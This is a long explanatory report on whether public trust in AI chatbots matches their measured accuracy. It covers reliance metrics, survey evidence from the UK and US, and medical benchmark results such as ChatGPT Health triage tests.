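# Does public trust in AI match its reliability? Evidence from medicine, law, finance and news

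## What it would mean for trust to match reliability

People now ask AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude about their symptoms, leases, pensions and the day's news. These products run on large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge amounts of text to produce answers in ordinary prose. Many of the answers are right, but some are wrong, and some contain hallucinations, which are false or invented statements that the model presents as fact.

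Pollsters ask people how much they trust AI with health, legal, financial or news questions. Other researchers put such questions to AI systems and count the correct answers. The two sets of percentages can't be compared directly to tell whether people trust AI too much or too little, because "trust" and "reliable" each cover several things that can vary separately.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

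Much of the vocabulary comes from research on autopilots, alarms and factory controls. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley classified the ways people go wrong with automation. Misuse is overreliance, as when an operator stops monitoring the machine or lets it bias a decision. Disuse is neglect, often caused by repeated false alarms. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, gives examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them.

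Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or a machine will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you have something to lose. Reliance is behavior, which they say trust "guides, but does not completely determine." A pilot can trust the autopilot but have no time to engage it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) points out that someone may also distrust a system and still have to depend on it.

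There are therefore two things to measure, trust and reliance. Trust, as a survey can capture it, is a person's stated willingness to believe or depend on an AI system. Reliance is what the person does with the output, such as accepting it, acting on it, checking it or throwing it out. The two are related, but only loosely. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who rated themselves as more willing to rely on an AI system did follow its advice more often, with a correlation of 0.425, which means the self-ratings account for about 18% of the variation in behavior.

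### Too much trust, compared with what?

Over-trust means trusting or relying on AI more than its reliability on the task warrants, and under-trust means doing so less than it warrants. How much reliance is warranted also depends on how accurate the person would be without the AI. Someone who would be right half the time should defer to a system that is right 70% of the time, but someone who would be right nine times in ten probably should not. Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) include this comparison in their account of misuse and disuse in *A Framework of Automation Use*. A rational person relies on an automated aid when doing so brings the larger gain or the smaller loss, and ignores it otherwise.

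Their experiments for the US Army suggest how easily people can trust a machine too much or too little. Participants saw photographs of terrain for about three-quarters of a second each and had to say whether a camouflaged soldier was present. A software aid also gave a verdict. When participants saw the verdict before deciding, they erred 27% of the time when the aid was wrong and 13% of the time when it was right, so they were more likely to accept a wrong verdict than to reject a right one. This fits automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking, even against other evidence.

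In companion studies, the aid gave its verdict only after people had made their own decisions. Participants then chose whether a small reward would depend on their own decisions or the aid's. Among those who had learned that the aid was far more accurate than they were, 81% chose their own. The final tasks differed, so timing may not be the whole explanation. Still, it is hard to conclude from these results that people "over-trust" or "under-trust" such software in general.

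### Three kinds of match

Suppose someone claims that public trust in AI matches its reliability. They could mean any of three things.

Saying that trust matches reliability could mean that the average level of trust is right. For example, people might think AI gives correct answers about 80% of the time, and it does. This agreement between trust or confidence and the actual rate of correct answers is called calibration.

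Trust matching reliability could mean that people trust AI more in fields where it is more accurate. In Lee and See's terms, trust has poor resolution when large differences in what a machine can do produce only small differences in trust. It has low functional specificity when a person holds one opinion of the whole system and applies it to every part.

Trust matching reliability could also mean that people trust right answers more than wrong ones. This is called discrimination, and it concerns individual answers, whatever the average level of trust.

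None of these guarantees the next. Imagine a chatbot that is right 95% of the time on one subject and 65% on another. A user who assumes 80% for both has the average right but misses the difference between the subjects. A second user, who assumes 75% and 45%, has the difference right but underestimates both rates by 20 points. A third user knows both rates but can't tell which answers within each subject are wrong. This user is well calibrated but would still act on a wrong dosage if the chatbot gave one.

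### Eighty out of a hundred

For individual answers, the basic tool is a table with four cells.

| | Person accepts the answer | Person rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Good advice used | Good advice lost |
| **AI is wrong** | Error gets through | Error caught |

Appropriate reliance means accepting AI output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A single acceptance rate can't measure this. It takes two measurements, one for good outputs and one for bad, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains.

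A user whose acceptance rate matches a system's accuracy can look calibrated and still accept most of its errors. If a system gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and a user accepts 80 at random, the user will on average accept 64 of the right answers and 16 of the 20 wrong ones. The user will also reject 16 right answers. Other users who accept 80 answers could do much better or somewhat worse.

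| User who accepts 80 of 100 | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect discrimination | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Random acceptance | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Worst possible | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point with a system that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow it two-thirds of the time. Their final decisions could be anywhere from 33.3% to 100% correct. The range is widest when the acceptance rate equals the accuracy rate, the case that looks most reassuring.

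Real people's results can be close to those in the random row. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Three car experts had decided the correct answers, and the researchers picked the listings so that the AI was right on exactly 75% of them. One group saw the most detailed display, with separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, an overall verdict, and an explanation for each. This group accepted 74.1% of the advice, which nearly matches the AI's accuracy if we compare only the averages.

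Yet the advice was wrong on 25% of trials, and people accepted the wrong advice on 16.1% of all trials. If they had accepted advice at random at the same overall rate, that figure would have been about 18.5%. They accepted 77% of the correct advice and 65% of the incorrect advice, so they had some ability to tell the two apart, though not much.

The comparison with the plainest display is more discouraging. People who saw only the overall verdict, with no explanation, accepted 68% of correct advice and 56% of incorrect advice, a gap of about 12 points. With all the extra detail, the gap was about 13 points. The richer display mostly made people accept advice more often. Because the AI was usually right, that raised their share of correct decisions from 61.8% to 66.9%. *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy* (Schoeffer et al.) describes how "blindly" following more of the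 advice can increase expected accuracy while people get no better at spotting errors.

### An accepted error can be a reasonable choice

The four-cell table has its own weakness, because decisions are classified in it by how they turned out. If an answer had a 95% chance of being right and you had no better source, accepting it was sensible, even if it turns out to be wrong. In the table, that decision still counts as an error that got through, and many researchers would call it over-reliance.

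Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that this habit leads to contradictions. When a person working with an AI does worse than the AI alone, the natural conclusion is that the person relied on it too little. Yet researchers who apply the usual definition to such experiments often find that most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, which they label as relying too much.

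Their remedy compares the real person with an ideal one who has the same information. They look only at cases where the person's own first answer differs from the AI's, since otherwise "following the AI" means nothing. They then need four scores:

- R is the score of an ideal decision-maker who makes the best use of every available clue about whom to follow.
- R₀ is the score from always following the AI or always following the human, whichever is better.
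- Rₘ is the ideal decision-maker's score when forced to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did.
- B is the real person's score.

R − R₀ is the most that combining human and AI could add, and losses are measured as fractions of it. The loss from following the AI too often or too rarely is (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀). The loss from following it on the wrong occasions, called discrimination loss, is (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀).

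Suppose the 100 questions in the earlier example are yes-or-no questions on which the user's first answer differed from the system's, and the clues would let an ideal user sort right answers from wrong ones perfectly. Then R is 100 and R₀ is 80. The random user makes 68 correct decisions, accepting 64 good answers and catching 4 errors. The shortfall of 32 is all discrimination loss, because the user followed the system at the ideal rate of 80%. That is 1.6 times the 20 correct decisions that teamwork could have added. A user who accepts all 100 answers gets 80 right, with a reliance loss of 1 and no discrimination loss.

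Without those clues, nobody could tell the good answers from the bad, and the ideal user would accept all 100 rather than 80, because the system is right four times as often as the user. Matching acceptance to accuracy is a sensible target only for someone who can tell which answers to reject, and a layperson reading a fluent paragraph of legal advice may not be able to.

### "Somewhat" is not a percentage

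These calculations require a record of what people did with particular answers. Surveys rarely include one. They measure how many people chose phrases such as "trust somewhat" or "trust a great deal."

Suppose a poll finds that 60% of adults trust AI at least somewhat with health questions, and a test finds that a chatbot answers 80% of health questions correctly. The 20-point difference doesn't measure under-trust, because the first figure is a percentage of people and the second is a percentage of answers. The same poll result could reflect very different beliefs about the chatbot's accuracy. If the 60% who trust it think it is always right and the rest think it is right half the time, the average estimate is 80%, which matches the test. If the 60% think it is right 70% of the time and the rest think it is right 20% of the time, the average estimate is 50%, far below the test result.

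Survey respondents may not be thinking about accuracy. Lee and See distinguish three grounds for trusting a machine: how well it performs, how it works and what its makers built it to do. Someone who tells a pollster they don't trust AI with their finances could believe its answers are accurate but suspect the company's motives.

Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, reviewed 96 studies and left out any that measured trust without defining what the system could do. If an explanation makes people trust a system more, nobody can tell whether that is an improvement or a mistake without knowing how good the system is.

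A survey could make trust easier to compare with accuracy by asking people how many answers out of 100 they expect a named product to get right on a stated kind of question. Ordinary trust ratings can still help compare fields. If the same people rate AI on the same scale for medicine and for law, researchers can compare the order of their ratings with the order of the accuracy scores, without having to convert an answer like "somewhat" into a particular rate.

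### Reliability isn't one number either

Reliability is how often a system answers people's questions correctly and safely, including when someone repeats or rewords a question. It depends on which product people use, what they ask, who grades the answer and how many times they ask.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the last of these can matter. The Google researchers wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. On the same questions, those five reached 100% when they had four tries and got credit for any success, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and related variants.

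Simple compounding accounts for much of a drop like that. If a model has a 97% chance of being right each time and its errors are independent, it gets four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. In that sense, a person who consults a chatbot every day is using a less reliable product than a person who asks it one question.

The choice of product matters even more. Across 12 representative models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, including smaller and faster ones, the consistent score ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. A poll question about "AI" covers all of them. The kind of question matters too. Kelly and colleagues trace 73% of wrong answers to visual perception, so a user who uploads a photograph has a different chance of getting a wrong answer from one who types a question.

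Many tests use one LLM to mark another's answers, and *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) examines how dependable the resulting scores are. Part of the noise in these scores comes from the choice of grader, and adding questions doesn't remove it. On three of four benchmarks, two graders marking 30 questions gave more dependable results than one grader could with any number of questions. On the fourth, a single grader needed 153 questions to match them. A score from a large test can therefore look precise and still depend heavily on which LLM marked it.

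The 96% to 98% figure also needs careful interpretation. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries and the failure would strike people as absurd. This makes the exam good at exposing lapses but unsuitable for estimating everyday error rates. Measuring how often the same models get a drug interaction or a filing deadline wrong would require testing them on those subjects.

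## What people say in surveys, field by field

Pollsters rarely ask the same people the same question about several fields, so it is hard to tell whether trust in AI changes with the subject. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, come closest to doing this. In December 2025 they asked 2,002 UK adults how much they trust the accuracy of information from AI chatbots on six topics. Each person rated two randomly chosen topics on a four-point scale from "not at all" to "very much," which gave roughly 650 ratings per topic.

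| Topic | Trust chatbots at least somewhat | Trust them very much |
|---|---|---|
| Public services | 70.8% | 23.5% |
| Climate change | 69.8% | 24.4% |
| Legal matters | 69.0% | 18.7% |
| Health issues | 66.9% | 18.0% |
| Elections | 63.0% | 15.6% |
| Personal relationships | 37.6% | 9.7% |

Apart from relationship advice, the figures are close together. Law and health are two points apart, which could easily be chance with samples this size, and the full range, from elections to public services, is under eight points. People may think chatbots are about equally dependable on all five subjects, or they may have one opinion of chatbots and give it whatever the subject. We can't tell which from these figures. People do rate chatbots lower for relationship advice, but that is a different kind of help from looking up a fact and often has no correct answer.

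Enock and Margetts also found that, on all six topics, people trusted chatbots less than experts or online search, and more than social media or newspapers and television. People also trusted friends and family more than chatbots, except on climate change. Search engines now often show AI summaries with their links, so some people who trust search more than chatbots are reading a language model's answer when they search. This makes the comparison with search harder to interpret.

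### A sample full of chatbot users

How often people used chatbots predicted their trust better than anything else Enock and Margetts examined. They compared people who use chatbots at least weekly with everyone else, holding age, gender, education and political views constant. Weekly users' odds of trusting chatbots were 3.27 times as high on elections and 4.54 times as high on legal matters, with the other topics in between. Reading these odds ratios as "times as likely" exaggerates the difference. For example, if 50% of less frequent users trusted chatbots on law, an odds ratio of 4.54 would mean that about 82% of weekly users did, which is 1.6 times the share.

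Enock and Margetts recruited through Prolific, a website where volunteers sign up for studies, and this affects the headline figures. They matched the sample to the UK population on age, gender and region, but 92.7% of it had used a chatbot, compared with 58% of people nationally in an Ipsos survey for the BBC published in 2026. About 68% of the Prolific sample used a chatbot every week, against 35% in the Ipsos survey.

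A rough correction for the high share of weekly users in the sample lowers the trust figures for health and law but leaves both above half. If the odds ratio for health, 3.64, describes the raw gap between weekly users and the rest, then about 76% of weekly users and 47% of the others trusted chatbots on health. If weekly users made up 35% of the sample instead of 68%, the overall figure would fall from 67% to about 57%. The same calculation for law lowers the figure from 69% to 58%. This doesn't correct for other ways in which people who volunteer for online studies may be unusual. For instance, nearly 59% of these participants had a university degree, and 89% rated their own digital skills as good or very good.

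### Health: 18% or 76%?

American polls on health seem to show far less trust. Gallup and West Health, a group of nonprofits working on aging and healthcare costs, polled 5,660 US adults between October and December 2025. Gallup picks people for its panel at random instead of letting them sign up, according to West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026). Raynes and Maese's *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* reports that, among those who had used AI for health information in the past 30 days, 33% trusted its accuracy (4% strongly), 34% distrusted it and 33% did neither. In the same group, 14% said AI's advice had led them to skip a visit to a doctor or other provider.

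The Pew Research Center's figure is lower still. In October 2025 Pew polled 5,111 US adults, also from a randomly recruited panel, and asked those who ever get health information from chatbots how accurate it is. *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* (Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18% called it extremely or very accurate. Of people who get information from healthcare providers, 65% gave providers that rating, and 48% of those who use websites such as WebMD gave it to the websites. The figure for social media was 7%.

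So the share of people who trust AI on health could be 67%, 33% or 18%. Much of the difference comes from which answers the pollster counts as trust. In the Pew survey, 18% of users gave chatbots' health information a high rating for accuracy, another 58% called it "somewhat" accurate, and 23% said it was not too accurate or not at all accurate. Including the "somewhat" answers raises Pew's favorable share to 76%. In the British survey, 18.0% trusted chatbots "very much" on health, and including those who trusted them "somewhat" raises the share to 66.9%. The close match between the strongest answers is partly luck, given the different countries and samples. But comparing Britain's 67% with America's 18% would apply a looser standard to Britain.

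The West Health-Gallup figure is low for a different reason. *Trust in accuracy of AI-generated health information* lists "neither trust nor distrust" among the possible answers, and a third of recent users chose it. Enock and Margetts did not give their participants that option. Without it, the American trust figure could have been between 33% and 66%, depending on how the undecided third answered.

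Pew's results also show that people can like a source without thinking it very accurate. In the October poll, 48% of chatbot health users said the information was extremely or very convenient to get and 41% said it was extremely or very easy to understand, but only 18% of the same users rated it that highly for accuracy. When Pew polled 3,488 adults in June 2026, it asked about helpfulness instead. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, report that 47% of chatbot health users found the information extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful and only 5% not helpful. The difference between the helpfulness and accuracy ratings may not be due to wording alone, because the two polls are eight months apart and define users differently. Still, an answer that is only somewhat accurate can help someone decide what to ask a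 doctor.

Results differ again when surveys ask about AI in an industry. In December 2025, YouGov asked 1,287 US adults whether they trust AI in various sectors. For health and personal care, 23% said they trust it and 46% said they distrust it. The respondents included people who have never asked a chatbot a health question, and some may have been thinking of software used by hospitals or insurers.

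| Source | Who answered | What they rated | Favorable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasquini and colleagues | US users of chatbots for health | Accuracy of the information | 18% (76% with "somewhat") |
| YouGov | All US adults | AI in health and personal care | 23% |
| Raynes and Maese | US users in the past 30 days | Trust in the accuracy of information and advice | 33% |
| Kikuchi and colleagues | US users of chatbots for health | Helpfulness of the information | 47% (95% with "somewhat") |
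| Enock and Margetts | UK online volunteers | Trust in the accuracy of information | 18% "very much" (67% with "somewhat") |

Pasquini and colleagues found that 45% of Americans who get health information from chatbots often or extremely often rate it as highly accurate, compared with 13% of those who do so sometimes or rarely. They also found that half of Americans say they have at least some difficulty judging whether health information is accurate, whatever its source. Many of the people who rate a chatbot's accuracy therefore report difficulty making that kind of judgment.

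Trust also varies within health. In Pew's June poll, 39% of Americans said chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who use them for loneliness, and 19% said the opposite. For depression, 36% said they do more to hurt and 17% said they do more to help. These results fit the low British figure for relationship advice, and they suggest that a single number for "health" mixes views on lab results and medication questions with quite different views on loneliness and depression.

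### Money: expertise, information and industry

Polls about money give lower figures, but their questions also differ. In spring 2026 Gallup and Edward Jones, a financial services firm, asked Americans and Canadians how much confidence they have in various sources' expertise on managing money. Kemp, in *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*, reports that 79% of Americans have at least some confidence in financial advisors. No more than three in ten have at least some confidence in AI, and only 3% have a great deal. The Canadian results are similar.

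Edward Jones employs financial advisors, so it has an interest in how they compare with AI. Still, Fortune's *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice* (2026) reports a gap of about 50 points between the two, in a sample of 5,075 US adults with a margin of error of 1.8 points. But only about a quarter of Americans have a great deal of confidence in financial advisors.

Managing money takes more expertise than explaining financial terms, so a survey question about whether a chatbot is an expert at the first doesn't measure how many people would trust it with the second. Someone could trust ChatGPT to explain the difference between a mutual fund and an index fund but not to choose their pension investments. Taha Choukhmane, an associate professor at MIT's Sloan School of Management, made roughly this distinction in the Fortune article when he encouraged people to use AI "to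 explain and define."

When YouGov asked about AI in financial services, 19% of respondents said they trusted it and 48% said they distrusted it. They could have been thinking of a chatbot, a fraud alert or the software that turned down their loan application. In the same poll, 31% said they trusted AI in general at least somewhat to provide information or make recommendations. Four days later, in a separate sample of 1,187 people, only 18% said they would trust AI at least somewhat to make decisions or take actions, and 53% said they would not.

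YouGov asked the same Americans about both sectors and found slightly less trust in AI for finance (19%) than for health (23%). The gap between the British 67% for health and the American 30% for money is much larger, but those figures come from different countries, samples and questions, so the gap can't be attributed to the sector alone.

The finance poll also found less trust in AI among older people, while the British one found more when it compared people who use chatbots about equally often. Among Americans, 36% of millennials and 32% of Gen Z adults have at least some confidence in AI's financial expertise, against 15% of baby boomers. In the British poll, Enock and Margetts found that each extra decade of age raised the odds of trusting chatbots on health, law and elections by 12% to 14%. Kemp's figures are not adjusted for use, and only 7% of the baby boomers who had sought financial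 guidance had used AI for it, compared with about a quarter of the younger groups. Older people may trust AI less on average mainly because fewer of them use it.

### News: mostly the opinion of people who don't use it

The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford runs a yearly survey across dozens of countries. According to its *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 20% of the public trust news from AI chatbots, while 37% trust most news most of the time. Trust in chatbot news is 44% among people who use the chatbots and 17% among those who don't.

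Only 10% of people get news from a chatbot in a given week, so overall trust is close to trust among non-users. If we count that 10% as the users, the weighted average of users' trust (44%) and non-users' trust (17%) is about 20%, almost exactly the overall figure. If weekly use rose to 30% and the new users came to trust chatbots as much as today's users do, overall trust would rise to about 25% even if the chatbots were no more accurate.

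These results seem to conflict with the UK survey, in which people trusted chatbots more than newspapers and television on every topic. Differences between the samples probably explain much of the conflict. Nearly everyone in the UK survey had used a chatbot, and chatbot users in the Reuters survey also give chatbots a higher trust score (44%) than the general public gives the news (37%). The comparison isn't quite fair, because people who use chatbots for news are unusually keen on news and may also trust other outlets more than average.

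The questions also differ. "News from AI chatbots" suggests today's headlines, which may seem a strange thing to get from a chatbot, while "information about elections" could mean how to register to vote. It is also odd to treat chatbots and the press as competing sources, since chatbots get much of their information about current events from news organizations' reporting. And a third of the people who use chatbots for news ask them to assess how reliable a news source is.

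The Reuters Institute also found that in countries where more people trust news from chatbots, more people use chatbots for news. The link is considerably stronger than it is for social media, where people often come across news when they are there for something else. The comparison doesn't show whether people use chatbots because they trust them or come to trust them through use.

### Law: a tenant, a landlord and two chatbots

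Much of the opinion research on AI and law is about judges and courts. In *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026) studied a more everyday use. In June 2025 they surveyed 488 German adults, with quotas for age, gender and education. Participants read a story about a dispute between a tenant and a landlord. Each side asks a generative AI tool about its rights. They fail to agree, and in court another AI tool mediates between them without a human judge.

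Participants then rated on a five-point scale whether the benefits of AI outweigh the risks. The average was 3.29 for legal consultation and 3.28 for mediation, both just on the favorable side of the midpoint. The ratings were nearly the same even though an AI mediator could shape how a case ends, while asking a chatbot about your rental contract commits you to nothing. The EU's AI Act also treats this kind of mediation, but not consultation, as high-risk. A rent dispute may have seemed too minor for the difference to matter, and some participants described it as a simple case. People are warier when a person's freedom is at stake. In a 2018 Pew survey, 56% of Americans said it was unacceptable to use automated risk scores in parole decisions.

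Neither average is comparable to the 69% of UK participants who trust chatbots on legal matters, because a person can think a tool is often wrong and still judge it worth having, for example if they can't afford a lawyer. Kieslich and colleagues asked about trust more directly before participants read the story. Average agreement with three statements, that AI recommendations are trustworthy, generally fair and generally unbiased, was 2.92 out of 5, slightly below the midpoint. But those statements are about AI in general, and people may well view its fairness and its accuracy differently.

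People's free-text answers are more informative. For both tasks, the risk they named most often was that the AI would make mistakes or be too vague. The next most common worry about consultation was that the AI wouldn't know the applicable law, and about mediation it was the absence of a human. The benefits people mentioned were help with documents and procedures, and savings in time and money. Few expected better or more neutral decisions.

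Some participants considered how much they should trust AI. One would never rely on it in a legal dispute because it isn't always reliable. Another warned against following it blindly but would use it to catch points that both sides had overlooked. Others worried less about themselves than about people who would believe a chatbot's false statements and insist on them. A survey question with four or five answer options loses most of this detail. Someone who would use AI only to check for overlooked points and someone who would send a chatbot's letter without checking it might both tick "somewhat."

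In their German analysis, Kieslich and colleagues found no significant link between how often people use generative AI and how they weigh its benefits and risks in law. In the UK survey, however, use was the strongest predictor of trust. The results may differ because the German analysis held constant whether people think AI recommendations are trustworthy and fair, a belief that did predict the ratings. If using AI makes people trust it, or trusting it makes them use it, holding trust constant would hide much of the link between use and the ratings.

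### Sector differences across 251 studies

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviews 251 studies of public attitudes from 2011 to 2025. In several of the studies, people expect AI to do more good in health than in any other field, and in one survey of eight countries, 56% saw AI in healthcare as beneficial. People see much less benefit in AI that helps decide whom to hire or promote, especially in Western countries and Japan. Worries about AI in healthcare center on security and privacy, while distrust of its recommendations is a larger concern in finance and government.

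That last difference is relevant to reliability, because doubting a recommendation is closer to doubting its accuracy than worrying about a data leak is. But when one large international study asked people to rate a range of AI risks, cybersecurity came first, followed by manipulation, loss of privacy and loss of jobs, and bias and inaccuracy were generally lower. The Germans who put errors first were answering an open-ended question about one legal case. People who rate AI poorly in a general poll may be worried about hackers rather than accuracy.

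People's feelings about institutions affect the ratings too. Biały and colleagues describe "trust transfer," in which people who trust an organization also trust the AI it uses. In a British interview study about AI in childbirth care, participants regarded universities and the National Health Service as more trustworthy developers than private companies. If people like hospitals better than banks, they will probably rate AI in health as more trustworthy than AI in finance, even if the two systems are equally reliable.

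The review also has examples of how much people's answers depend on the way AI is described. In a 2020 American study, 264 visitors to a state fair trusted an AI diagnosis about as much as a doctor's, and for cancer they trusted the AI more. In an online study from the same year, people trusted human doctors more, and the gap was wider for more serious diseases. The state fair visitors were more confident in AI when the researchers had indicated that it could make a diagnosis, so a sentence of background in a questionnaire can evidently change people's answers. Different samples and tasks could account for some of the disagreement between the two studies.

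Biały and colleagues complain that studies use "trust," "acceptance" and "attitude" without defining them, and measure the same thing with different instruments. The papers in their collection use the word "trust" more than 100 times each on average, but only about a tenth are specifically about trust. Only 16 of the 251 studies are about generative AI, and the search ended in early 2025, so the sector differences mostly reflect what people thought of technologies like diagnostic software, facial recognition and self-driving cars. These differences may not apply to people using chatbots like ChatGPT, and the nearly equal British figures for law and health give some reason to doubt that they do.

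### Cooler attitudes, more use

Americans became more negative about AI between 2025 and 2026. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on a yearly poll with Bentley University, shows that the share of adults who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39%. The share who trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27%. The share who see more harm than good is now close to its 2023 level of 40%, and trust in businesses is still slightly higher than in 2023 and 2024.

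The change is largest among adults under 30. In this group, 47% now think AI does more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier. The share with at least some trust in businesses' use of AI fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with none rose from 29% to 41%. Adults under 30 are also the most likely to get health information from a chatbot.

In December 2025, YouGov asked 1,287 people how their trust had changed over the past year. 25% said it had fallen, 21% said it had risen and 47% said it was about the same. The four-point difference is about as large as the sampling error, though YouGov calls it a decline. People are also not very good at remembering what they thought a year ago.

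Meanwhile, the share of US adults who have used a chatbot rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, according to Pew figures reported in *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026). Regular users are much more trusting in every survey that separates them out, but greater use need not raise the trust measured by Bentley-Gallup, whose questions are mostly about AI's place in society. Over the same year, the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 73% to 79%. Someone who uses a chatbot every day and finds its answers good may worry about their job for that reason.

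Gallup also asked, in 2023 and again in 2026, whether AI does various tasks better than people, worse or about as well. Americans still tend to rate AI below people at medical and financial advice. But the share who say it is worse fell by five percentage points for medical advice and six for financial advice, and most of those who changed their view now think AI is about as good as a person. This is the poll question closest to reliability, and answers to it have become more favorable to AI while attitudes to AI overall have become more negative.

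## How accurate AI is in medicine

Most Americans who get health information from chatbots call it at least somewhat accurate. Scores in tests of medical AI range from about 35% to 95%, sometimes for the same models, because researchers test different things. Some give a model a complete written case and check its diagnosis. Others grade a model's answers to the kinds of questions patients ask. A few give people a chatbot and record what they decide to do.

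### Written cases with the facts filled in

LLMs now get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams, but real cases are messier than exam questions. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tried to follow a doctor's work more closely. At Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, they tested 21 models on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. As each case unfolds, the model picks out the conditions that could explain the symptoms (the differential diagnosis), then chooses tests, makes a final diagnosis and plans treatment. Medical students marked the responses against the manual's answers.

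The models' overall accuracy was between 81% and 90%, but their failure rate on differential diagnosis often exceeded 80%. Cha's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope in study*, a Washington Post report, describes the models as wrong 80% of the time, which is easy to misread. Models had to select all the answers that applied, and a response counted as a failure unless it included every correct option and no incorrect ones. The overall accuracy figure evidently includes partial credit. If a model judges each of seven listed conditions correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, it will get the whole list right only about 21% of the time.

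The models were still weakest at differential diagnosis. In a regression covering all of them, accuracy was about 21 percentage points lower on differential diagnosis than on final diagnosis. This matters to the public because someone who types in a few early symptoms is asking for a differential diagnosis, without the examination and lab results that make a final diagnosis easier.

Rao and colleagues also combine the five types of question into a single score, which ranges from about 0.64 to 0.78. This looks much worse than the accuracy figures, mostly because of how the score is calculated. It is the area of a five-sided chart with one accuracy figure at each corner, and area grows with the square of the sides, so a model with 80% accuracy on every type of question scores 0.64.

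The models included GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, all since replaced by newer ones. The researchers switched off web search and optional reasoning, so people using the full products might have gotten better answers. But the cases are public and may have been in the models' training data, which could have raised their scores. No doctors took the same test. Riddle (2026) notes in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* that LLMs have matched or beaten physicians on diagnostic reasoning in some studies.

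### How urgently to seek care

Someone with chest pain at home may need advice on whether to go to the hospital tonight more than a diagnosis. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool that gives this kind of advice, on January 7, 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York began testing it. They used 60 written cases in 16 versions each, for a total of 960 responses (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). The versions differed in the patient's race and sex, obstacles to care such as poor insurance, and whether the patient passed on a friend's opinion of the symptoms. Three doctors set the right answers on a four-level scale: stay home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

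Half of the cases had a single right answer, and ChatGPT Health was right on about 66% of these. It did well on cases of intermediate urgency, getting 93% right when the patient could wait weeks and 77% when the patient needed a doctor within two days. It was right on only 35% of the cases that people could manage at home, usually because it suggested a doctor's appointment. It was right on 48% of emergencies. In 33 of 64 emergency responses, it advised someone who needed the emergency department to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

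That last result, which news reports widely repeated, rests on two medical situations, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Each appeared with and without test results. The asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In an extra test with strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta, ChatGPT Health missed none of the emergencies in 128 responses. Pooling the two sets lowers the miss rate from 52% to 17%. Neither figure is the miss rate for emergencies in general, because both depend on which cases the researchers chose to write.

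In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) then ran one version of each of the 60 cases through six other models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The original test made the model choose a letter from A to D and did not let it ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also tried letting the models answer freely, and rewriting the cases in words a patient might use.

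| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 cases | Emergencies rated less urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's words | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's words | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, while the share of missed emergencies tripled. But with patients' wording and free-text answers, the LLM graders marked the advice in every missed emergency as "within 24 to 48 hours," though the responses generally urged the person to be seen the same day. Many responses were conditional, such as telling a diabetic patient to check their glucose and ketones and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't take them. A single doctor on the research team, who sampled 24 responses, thought this advice was appropriate and disagreed with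 the original team's view that the asthma case needed the emergency department. Because the models generated new answers for each format, the experiment can't separate a change in the advice from a change in how graders marked it.

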